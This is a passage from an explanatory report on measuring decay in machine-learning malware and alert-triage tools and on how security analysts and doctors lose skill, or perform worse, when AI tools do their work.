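*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows why this count can be more informative than the usual summary score, ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen malicious program above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Because it measures only the ranking, it doesn't depend on the threshold. If the scores of harmless programs rise but stay below those of malicious ones, ROC-AUC doesn't change, but some harmless programs may now cross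 the threshold.

Canale used BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. He trained a model on the first three months, set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and tested it on each of the following eleven months. These are six of them:

| Month | ROC-AUC | Actual false alarm rate | Share of malware from unseen families | Detection rate for unseen families |
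|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 0.05% | 1.3% | 70% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.35% | 1.8% | 78% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 0.62% | 2.3% | 75% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 0.05% | 11.9% | 96% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.06% | 18.1% | 94% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 0.10% | 11.7% | 89% |

ROC-AUC never fell below 0.9986, so a team that tracked only this score would have seen nothing wrong. In February, however, the model produced six times as many false alarms as its threshold was set to allow. A company that scanned 100,000 harmless programs that month would have had about 620 false alarms instead of 100.

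Counting alerts would have revealed the trouble in January and February but given little sign of the later rise in missed malware. The model missed 1.4% of all malware in February and 3.8% in July, by which time malware from families absent from the training data had grown to 18% of the month's total. Its false alarm rate in July was only 0.06%, below the target.

The study is a single-author preprint, so the exact figures need confirmation. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. It trained a similar model on a smaller part of BODMAS, from the first month of its data, and the model's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. Both studies found that the model aged, but the loss in *Trident* was larger than Canale's figures suggest, perhaps because its model had less training data.

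Chance also limits what a team can learn from alert counts. If the example team's tool passes about 1,000 alerts a month, random variation will typically move the total by about 30, so a month with 1,200 alerts is clearly unusual. But if decay makes the tool close 15 more attacks, the total falls by only 15, which the team couldn't distinguish from chance. If attacks rise at the same time, the total may not fall at all, as in the earlier example where the queue stayed at about 1,000.

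Harmless software can cause large changes in the alert rate. Canale tested a model that reads the raw bytes of programs and found that it flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar development tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools absent from its training data. Ordinary business events have smaller effects. In Canale's simulated company, a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised one system's false alarms from 30 to 35 a day.

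### Auditing closed alerts

To find out what the tool misses, analysts can investigate a random sample of the alerts it closed. Unlike the checks described so far, this audit can find kinds of attack that nobody has reported and that look normal to the model, but it is very inefficient when attacks are rare.

Suppose the example team checks 300 of its 9,000 closed alerts, or one in 30. If the tool still has its original detection rate of 95%, five of the closed alerts are real attacks, and each has a 29 in 30 chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that the audit finds none of them is about (29/30)⁵, or 84%. If the detection rate has fallen to 85%, 15 of the closed alerts are real attacks, and the chance of finding none is about (29/30)¹⁵, or 60%. The audit will therefore probably find no attacks even if the tool is missing three times as many as it did originally.

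An audit that finds no attacks doesn't rule out much worse performance either. When a random sample of n cases contains no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of attacks is roughly 3/n. For 300 alerts, this is 1%, or 90 missed attacks among the 9,000. If the tool passed 95 attacks and closed another 90, its detection rate would be only 51%, and the audit could still find none of the missed attacks.

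The chance of finding a missed attack rises slowly with sample size. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 15 missed attacks, the team would have to check about 1,630 closed alerts, more than its analysts investigate in a month. Combining a year of monthly audits is more realistic. If the tool was closing five attacks a month, 300 checks a month would find about two of them over the year. But two finds in 3,600 checks still give a 95% upper bound of about 16 missed attacks a month, and a yearly total is little help in judging whether the tool got worse last month.

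The team can find more attacks per hour by checking alerts that scored just below the threshold, or that involve a machine from a confirmed attack. This sample doesn't represent all closed alerts, so the team can't use it directly to estimate the detection rate. It would also tend to leave out the attacks that the model scored lowest. The calculations also assume that analysts recognise every attack in the sample, but the example team's analysts confirm 90% of the attacks they see, so the audit would miss some.

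### Replaying attacks with known answers

Real attacks are scarce among closed alerts, so a team can add seeded cases, which are cases with known answers, to the normal flow of work to test the tool or the analyst. The team might replay the recorded evidence of an old attack or carry out a harmless imitation of a new one on its own network. If it only wants to test the tool, it can remove the case once the tool has made its decision.

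Suppose the example team runs 100 seeded attacks when the tool is new and another 100 a year later. If the detection rate has fallen from 95% to 85%, the expected difference is 10 percentage points. The standard error, or typical chance variation in that difference, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.042

The fall is about 2.4 standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. An audit of 300 closed alerts could barely distinguish the same two detection rates. Detecting smaller changes takes many more seeds. To distinguish 95% from 90% as clearly, the team would need more than 300 seeds in each round.

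To measure decay, the team has to keep adding seeds based on attacks reported since the model was trained. A fixed model gives the same verdict on the same input, so replaying last year's attacks can reveal that a data feed has broken or that a vendor has replaced the model, but not that attackers have changed their methods. The team therefore needs a fixed set of seeds to check the tool and its data, and a regularly updated set to test the tool against new threats.

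Canale's simulation suggests how much familiar seeds can overstate a model's detection rate. The simulation contained 26 types of attack, and Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 of them. The best tuned system caught 97% of attacks of those 16 types and 30% of attacks of the other ten types. A team that drew all its seeds from attacks it already knew would have reported 97%. The simulated attacks were simpler than real ones, and the ten later types may have been harder to detect for reasons other than being unfamiliar, so the gap may be a different size at a real company.

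Seeds can also be distinguishable from real attacks. If every seed comes from a test account or carries an old date, the tool may handle it differently. Canale tested for this by training simple models to pick out the planted events using only one kind of information each. Record identifiers gave a ROC-AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while timing gave 0.63, a weak clue. A team could run the same check on its own seeds.

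The simulation also shows that routine statistics can hide missed attacks. A language model that reviewed alerts reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three. This would look like a success on a dashboard of closed alerts, but between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier detection stage had found lost all their alerts. Canale could count these losses only because he had planted the attacks. He recommends counting both the alerts that the model closes and the attacks that lose every alert, since one attack may set off several alerts.

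Seeded attacks are based on existing knowledge, so they can't represent an attack that nobody has discovered yet. A team therefore has reason to keep auditing random closed alerts even when its results on seeded attacks are good.

### Repairing a model that has decayed

Before retraining, a team should rule out a faulty data feed or a change in prevalence. Sometimes it only needs to move the threshold. In February 2020, Canale's model still ranked nearly all the malware above the harmless programs, so a higher threshold would probably have brought false alarms back to 0.1% while missing only slightly more malware. But setting a threshold that strict requires a lot of recent harmless data, because only about ten in 10,000 harmless programs should score above it.

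When a repair involves more than setting a new threshold, Pendlebury and colleagues weigh its effect on performance against the work of labelling cases and the number of cases the model leaves undecided.

**Retraining on a schedule** is the simplest repair. Canale compared the original BODMAS model with one that he retrained every month:

| Month | Malware missed, original | Malware missed, retrained | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, retrained |
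|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.62% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

By the summer, retraining had cut missed malware by more than four fifths, but its benefits were less reliable from month to month. It didn't reduce January's false alarms, which suggests that something unusual in that month's harmless programs caused them, rather than the model's age. In February, retraining removed almost all the false alarms, but the retrained model missed nearly three times as much malware as the original. Saul and colleagues found a smaller benefit on the same collection, with monthly updates raising the average detection rate from 93.6% to 95.8% and lowering the false alarm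 rate from 0.10% to 0.08%.

In both experiments, the labels came with the data. BODMAS contains about 9,600 programs for each month, and an average company would need 120 days to label them at 80 a day. Antivirus services can label many programs cheaply, but no such service exists for a company's own login or email alerts. If the team saves work by treating every closed alert as harmless, retraining will teach the new model to repeat the old one's misses.

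**Retraining only when a test signals drift** takes fewer rounds of training than retraining on every new batch of data. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested this on 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. A small neural network averaged 82.5% accuracy when they never retrained it and 96.7% when they retrained it on every new batch of 50 apps. When they retrained it only after a clustering-based test signalled drift, it averaged 94.8% with 58% fewer retrainings. Their boundary test, described earlier, generally did better still.

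A security team should expect weaker results than these. The models had to tell malware families apart rather than separate malware from harmless programs. The drift tests also examined samples already known to belong to a single family, and a team would need labels to sort its cases that way. The models that the researchers never retrained had each learnt from only 60 apps, so their poor performance is unsurprising. The researchers also tuned their models on the test data and describe the results as an upper bound.

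**Retraining on selected cases**, or active learning, focuses labelling on the cases that should improve the model most. Analysts label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, or those that a method like Transcend rejects, and the team adds them to the training data. Saul and colleagues describe this as the predominant response to drift, effective but expensive because it needs experts. If the model classifies a new attack as harmless with high confidence, that attack won't be selected for labelling, so analysts should also label some randomly chosen closed alerts.

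A model retrained mainly on new cases can also lose its ability to recognise old ones, which matters because attackers reuse old tools. Some systems mix older samples into each round of retraining. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* also describes MADAR, which retrains on both typical and unusual past samples so that it doesn't have to train on the whole archive every time.

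**Declining to decide** means sending doubtful cases to analysts and leaving the model as it is. A team that already uses Transcend can do this from the first day of a change, before it has enough labels to retrain. The analysts' decisions then provide some of those labels. But the number of doubtful cases rises when threats change fastest, which is also when analysts are likely to be busiest. This approach also depends on having analysts who can judge cases that the model can't.

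Saul and colleagues hope to avoid most retraining by choosing features that last longer. Their system, Trident, combines an ordinary classifier with a language model that writes detection rules from reports of what programs did in a test environment. Its F1 stayed at 0.975 over the year in which the ordinary classifier's fell to 0.91. But the language model, Gemini 3, came out about five years after the newest program in BODMAS, so the result has the same weakness as Moirae's.

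**Rolling back** to an earlier version is the quickest repair when an update has made a tool worse. It can't help against new threats, because the old version was trained on even older data. The team has to keep the old model, its threshold and its settings, and test both versions on the same recent seeds before switching. Such a test would probably have exposed the retrained BODMAS model's extra misses in February, and the team could have kept the original with a higher threshold for another month. Customers of a hosted tool can't roll back if the vendor has withdrawn the old version.

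## How analysts lose skill when the tool does the work

Auditing closed alerts, labelling new attacks and judging the cases a model rejects all require analysts who can work without the tool. Analysts may perform poorly without it because they have lost a skill or never had it. They may also have the skill but search less carefully, because they expect the tool to help or expect to find nothing. A refresher course can restore a forgotten skill, but it will do little to make an analyst search more carefully.

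### Forgetting through disuse

Studies of skill decay test people at the end of training and again after a period in which they haven't used the skill. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 such results, most of them from laboratories. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

d = (mean score at the later test − mean score at the end of training) / standard deviation of the scores

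If d is −1, the average person now scores about as well as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom among 100 newly trained people. d doesn't measure what share of the skill has been lost.

The average loss was −0.95. It was larger for cognitive tasks, which involve perception, problem solving and decisions (−1.15), than for physical tasks, which involve strength and coordination (−0.75). Triage is a cognitive task, so analysts probably face the larger loss.

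Longer gaps did not always bring larger losses. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, but only for procedural skills, which end in a physical action. The table shows Tatel's accuracy results, with the number of data points in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, procedural skills |
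|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The gap in the first week may mean that people forget facts and rules sooner than actions, or it may arise because the two collections contain different studies. Neither collection has much data on the periods that matter most to a security team. Arthur and colleagues' abstract gives a loss of −1.4 after more than a year, but their detailed results give −1.27, from only three data points.

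A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), uses far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 of a standard deviation for each month without practice, and speed fell by 0.06. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Arthur and colleagues also found larger losses in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). An analyst who is out of practice may therefore still work fast enough to seem competent while making more mistakes.

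Tatel's thesis, which apparently uses the same collection of studies, predicts that accuracy falls by 1.18 standard deviations after one year without practice and 2.12 after two. The analyst from the earlier example spent two years reading an AI agent's accounts of suspicious logins. A loss of 2.12 would take an average performer down to the bottom 2% of newly trained people. That almost certainly overstates her decline, because she had traced logins for six years, still works on real cases, and may get some mental practice from following the agent's reasoning. Tatel found slower decline on real-world tasks than on artificial ones. Accuracy also fell more slowly, by about 0.06 of a standard deviation a month, in studies where people had occasional chances to use the skill.

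Her long experience should also help. Practising beyond the required standard is called overlearning. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a task without error, five more attempts are 50% overlearning. Earlier reviewers considered it the best protection against forgetting, but Arthur and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because only 30 of their data points included the relevant information and the amount of overlearning varied little.

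Workplace studies show smaller losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time. Even in Tatel's data, time without practice explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses between studies. An analyst who has completely stopped tracing logins will probably be measurably worse at it within a year, but it is hard to predict from these averages how much worse.

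Forgotten skills can return with practice, so a refresher for a former expert should take less time than the original training. People may begin to relearn a task during the test meant to measure what they have retained, which is why *Procedural skill retention and decay* recommends separating relearning from retention.

### When juniors lose their routine cases

A junior analyst who starts after the tool arrives learns from far fewer harmless alerts. If ten analysts share the example team's alerts equally, each one used to handle 1,000 a month and now handles 100. Those 100 include almost as many attacks as before, but less than a tenth as many harmless alerts.

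Analysts who rely on the tool see a biased sample of attacks. The tool passes on the attacks it detects and closes those it misclassifies as harmless activity. The analysts therefore get no practice on the cases they would have to recognise to notice that the tool is failing.

Learners can also pick up wrong ideas from a tool. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish never-skilling from "mis-skilling", which means learning a flawed skill that passes for a real one. For example, a junior analyst might read hundreds of AI reports that treat links to a genuine file-sharing site as harmless. When attackers start using the site, he makes the same mistake as the model and has no independent experience to correct him.

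Never-skilling spreads through a team as staff turn over, whereas deskilling affects analysts one at a time. If a centre with turnover as high as the university's gave every newcomer an AI agent from the first day, within about two years almost nobody on the team would have learnt the work without one. The senior analysts who could have taught the manual method would also have left.

The loss isn't inevitable. Most of the thousand alerts in a junior analyst's old queue were repetitive, and he could spend the time he saves on harder investigations. How he uses the tool also matters. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which students who asked AI to explain concepts retained more than those who had it write for them. But doing better work with the tool doesn't prove that someone has learned. In another study the paper cites, AI improved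 junior patent lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers', but the juniors showed no average gain on a later task without it.

A junior analyst who has missed this practice needs both cases to work on and someone to tell him which of his answers are wrong.

### Less effort when help is expected

People can also perform worse without a tool before they have had time to forget their skills. Riva and colleagues describe experiments in which 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading problems, some with an AI assistant. After about ten minutes, those with the assistant lost access to it. They then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Riva and colleagues note that the drop may reflect motivation or the need to adjust to new conditions.

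An analyst who expects an AI summary might likewise skim the log it summarizes. She can still read the log as well as ever, and may do so as soon as she knows that no summary is coming. The experiments don't show how long that adjustment takes, so a poor result on an unaided test on the first morning without a tool could reflect low effort rather than lost ability.

Continued low effort can lead to a loss of ability, because an analyst who always skims the logs no longer practises reading them. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported more productivity and satisfaction, while those who saw it as a rival did more to maintain their skills. The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show that either attitude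 changed anyone's skill. It does suggest that the people most satisfied with a tool may be the least likely to practise without it.

### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews how people respond to automated systems that are usually right. In the paper, "complacency" means monitoring a system too little to catch its failures, which happens mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. "Automation bias" means using a tool's advice as a shortcut in place of one's own search and judgement. The two overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey explain both largely through attention.

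Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is the error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, an AI agent reports that a login from Lisbon belongs to an employee on holiday, and the analyst closes the case without noticing that the same employee logged in from the office an hour earlier. The agent's claim was specific enough to check, and the record that contradicted it was available.

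In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool raised no alarm. For example, an employee phones about an odd email, and the analyst tells him not to worry because the tool closed the alert. Or the tool's report covers one infected laptop but omits a second that contacted the same address, and the analyst never searches for others. Every statement in the report is true, so checking each one wouldn't reveal the omission. The analyst would have to ask what a complete report should contain.

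Many of the tool's missed attacks don't involve automation bias. If nobody looks at the 9,000 closed alerts, the organisation has decided to let the tool close them without review, and the analysts haven't been complacent.

Experience offers little protection against complacency and automation bias, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. Wrong advice can also do more harm than no advice. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than those of students who received no explanation. These errors can begin as soon as people trust a tool, and a retrained analyst may keep making them.

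### Losing the ability to check

An analyst who has lost the ability to check the agent's work may look carefully and still miss an error that an analyst with automation bias could find if she looked. To check the agent's account of the Lisbon login, an analyst has to know which records would contradict it, where to find them and how a stolen session differs from a genuine one. She would need largely the same knowledge to investigate the login herself, so it fades when she no longer does such investigations, and a junior analyst may never acquire it.

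Analysts also need separate practice in checking the tool's reports, because finding one wrong step in a fluent report is different from reading a raw log. A reliable tool makes few errors for analysts to learn from, and they never discover many of them.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) offer tentative evidence in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time, and let them use ChatGPT to solve four maths problems. On the hardest problem, about 48% of answers were correct, but confidence was nearly 35 percentage points higher. Participants were less sure that they could prove an answer than that it was right.

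The study had no control group, and accuracy fell from one problem to the next because the problems got harder. It therefore shows that people struggle to check difficult AI answers, but not that using AI made them worse at checking them. Tsim and colleagues cite more direct evidence that people who rely more on AI detect fewer of its errors but remain just as confident.

### Confidence that doesn't fall with skill

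Analysts who knew that their skill had faded could ask for practice, but novices, at least, judge themselves poorly. Tsim and colleagues describe a study in which 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and between 95% and 98% overestimated their performance. These students had not lost any skill, so the result applies better to a junior analyst than to an experienced one.

Experienced people sometimes notice when they are out of practice. Tatel cites a study of military doctors returning from deployment, who doubted their ability to perform routine procedures, especially those they had rarely done while away. The correlation between recent exposure and confidence was 0.64. These doctors, however, knew exactly which procedures they had stopped performing.

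An analyst who works with an AI agent gets a more misleading signal about her own skill. She reads about logins every day, and most of the investigations end with a sensible answer. She may naturally count that success as partly her own, even if she hasn't traced a login for a year. If speed also lasts longer than accuracy, as the research on skill decay suggests, the work will still feel easy when she first tries it alone. Marked results on unaided cases should lower her confidence, but she won't get them during an ordinary shift with the tool.

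### When attacks are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if their skill hasn't changed. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. After long runs of images without a target, people stop searching sooner.

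If the example team's tool went offline, its analysts would move from the filtered queue, where the prevalence of attacks is 9.5%, to the raw stream, where it is 1%. That is almost the same change as in the experiment, where moving from 10% to 1% multiplied the misses by nearly 1.9. The analysts normally miss 10% of the attacks they see, so the same increase would make them miss about 19%. They would then confirm about 81 attacks in 100, compared with about 86 when the team has the tool.

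This example is only an illustration, since reading an alert is different from searching an image, and it ignores the strain of handling ten times as many alerts. Still, a manager who saw the analysts' detection rate drop from 90% to 81% might easily blame deskilling, even though the analysts had forgotten nothing. Their performance should recover when attacks become common in their queue again.

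The effect also weakens the audits of closed alerts described earlier. Only about one in 1,800 of those alerts would be an attack, a much lower rate than in any of Wolfe and colleagues' conditions. An auditor may well miss a larger share of attacks there than in the normal queue, so an audit that finds nothing is even less reassuring than the sampling calculations suggest.

### A mathematical model of delegation

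Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to predict how skill changes as people hand more work to AI. Their model follows human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate, D. Both run from 0 to 1. If everyone delegates to the same extent, the equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes. People learn from the work they still do, at a speed set by α, and forget through the work they delegate, at a speed set by β. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. In the second equation, K is the capability of the AI. People delegate more when K is greater than H, an effect with strength γ, and when others delegate too, an effect with strength δ. Delegation reduces skill, which makes further delegation more attractive.

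If people delegate everything, D is 1 and the learning term disappears. Capability then follows a simple curve:

H(t) = H(0) × e^(−βt)

Park and colleagues set the decay rate β at 0.02 a week for doctors who search for bowel growths with AI assistance. At that rate, capability falls to e^(−0.24), or 79% of its starting level, after 12 weeks, to 59% after 26 weeks, and to 35% after a year.

The 12-week value agrees with a field study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 21%, because Park and colleagues calculated β from that same fall, using β = −ln(1 − decline) / t. The formula would have matched a fall of 5% or 50% just as well. They did the same for school exams, navigation and flying, and they acknowledge that each fit has zero degrees of freedom, so no data remain to test it. The later points on the curve are predictions, including a loss of nearly two thirds of ability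 in a year, which is hard to believe of experienced doctors who keep examining patients.

Some of the declines don't measure forgetting either. In the school experiment, students who had used GPT-4 scored 17% lower than classmates who hadn't. They had learnt less, whereas β is supposed to describe the loss of skills already learnt. For flying, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots on a test of awareness as a 38% loss of capability in the average pilot.

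The main prediction is a sudden collapse in capability. In simulations, average capability falls from 0.59 when K is 0.85 to 0.16 when K is 0.90. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI then raises it by 92%, but only to 0.31.

The equations show where much of this steepness comes from. Suppose a manager fixes D, and α is three times β, which is close to the ratio that Park and colleagues estimated from international school tests. Ignoring ε, capability settles at

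H = 1 − βD / (α(1 − D))

Capability is 67% when people delegate half their work, 50% when they delegate 60%, 22% at 70% and zero at 75%. The steep fall depends on the factor (H + ε), which makes people learn more slowly the less they can already do. Without that factor, capability at 75% delegation is 50% instead of zero. Beginners at many tasks improve quickly, so the assumption that they learn slowly needs separate evidence before anyone relies on the 75% threshold.

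Park and colleagues also argue that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, because relearning from near zero would proceed at a rate of about αε. However, learning in their equation speeds up as soon as capability, H, exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01 and no AI use, capability rises from zero to 50% in about 4.6/α, compared with the 100/α their argument implies. If α is three times β, this recovery takes only about twice as long as losing half of one's capability under full delegation. In their own sensitivity test, reducing ε from 0.25 to 0.01 made recovery 2.8 times longer, not the 25 times their argument implies.

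The school data are the model's broadest test. With internet use as a proxy for delegation, the model closely fits 102 maths scores from 15 countries (R² = 0.946). But many other things changed in schools as internet use grew, and the average score fell by only 5.6% over two decades, too little to show whether capability collapses at a threshold. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) use different equations in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, and in their model AI can either strengthen or weaken human reasoning. They regard irreversible decline as an open question that only long-term data can settle.

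## What happened to performance when the tool was taken away

Several studies have tested people after a tool failed or was taken away. Recent evidence on deskilling comes mostly from medicine, while evidence on never-skilling comes mostly from classrooms and short experiments.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well the doctor looks. It differs from the detection rate used for the example team because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed.

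In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The centres installed an AI tool in late 2021. It then switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while the doctors got used to the tool.

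| Examinations without AI | Before installation (795) | After installation (648) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 6 | 8 |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. *The enrichment paradox* based its decay rate for doctors on a fall of this size. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Other specialists doubted that AI had caused the fall.

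The earlier and later patients differed in ways that could affect the comparison. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of younger ones. But the later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The study couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, though, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, therefore thinks that differences between the patients probably still affect the comparison.

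The doctors' working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or haste alone might have lowered the doctors' detection rate.

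Data on withdrawal time could have helped test this explanation. Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Zhou notes that it could significantly affect how many adenomas the doctor finds. Budzyń and colleagues did not have this data and list its absence among their study's limitations.

Critics also point out that the other outcomes did not clearly fall, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection seems weaker than the first two. The number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main measure, but it varies so much between patients that the study was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas were rare in both periods, so their number would not reliably show a moderate loss of skill.

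The results on days with AI are harder to explain by deskilling. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, compared with 28.4% before the tool was introduced, though that gap could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without the tool. Deskilling could do so only if the loss of skill reduced detection by more than the tool increased it.

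Alternatively, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, trials comparing days with and without AI exaggerate the tool's benefit. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had also been using AI.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the adenoma detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them seen by the five women. The rate also fell furthest at the two centres where it was highest to begin with. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

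Even if AI caused the whole fall, reduced effort is a more plausible explanation than doctors forgetting how to find adenomas. Forgetting through disuse usually requires people to stop practising, but these doctors averaged only about 39 examinations with AI in the study data and continued to do about as many without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Similarly, in the arithmetic and reading experiments described earlier, people gave up more often after losing an AI assistant.

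In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over the search, doctors may move their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This could be a sensible way to work with the tool and still leave them worse without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that the main measure left out sessile serrated lesions, another type of precancerous growth.

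Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the loss might well be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They did not address withdrawal times. They said their study was designed "to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study. Two other colonoscopy studies now provide relevant evidence, and neither found a decline.

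Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025 (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more.

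| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results barely changed. This study is the closest so far to a trial that takes an AI tool away from experienced professionals. But it is a weak test of dependence, because the tool had not helped them. Some may have largely ignored it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such software, and some participants found its sound signal disturbing.

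The trial also does not rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. This interval overlaps with the Polish one when both are expressed as odds ratios, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Results for individual doctors varied widely. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, although the 27.7% comes from only 47 examinations.

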